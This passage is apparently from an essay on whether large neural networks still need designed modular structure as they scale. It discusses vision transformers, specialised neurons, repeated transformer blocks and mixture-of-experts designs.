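Many machine-learning researchers think that designed structure becomes unnecessary as models and datasets grow, because a large enough network can learn whatever structure it needs. Vision transformers fit this view, since they overtook convolutional networks only after training on far more images. The 46-task experiment also supports it, because the six models developed specialised neurons without designed modules. Frontier models can now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved several famous mathematical conjectures.

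This argument is stronger against designing modules into a network than against modularity itself. A large network that learns its own modules may still depend on them, even though engineers didn't have to build them. The models that researchers have examined closely have some specialised neurons and many shared ones, so they don't settle whether large networks need modules.

We also cannot tell from the performance of frontier models how much designed structure they need, because developers often keep the details of their architecture secret. Even an ordinary transformer has a great deal of structure. The six models that Han and colleagues studied share weights between positions and repeat the same kind of block 40 to 88 times. Engineers usually enlarge such a model by adding blocks or widening them, so scaling relies on repetition and successive stages of processing.

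Scaling has also encouraged engineers to divide networks into more separate parts. Nakamura and colleagues describe mixture-of-experts designs as standard in the most advanced systems. Because computation is expensive, dividing a network this way lets engineers build larger models than they could otherwise afford to run, even when the parts don't correspond to recognisable skills.
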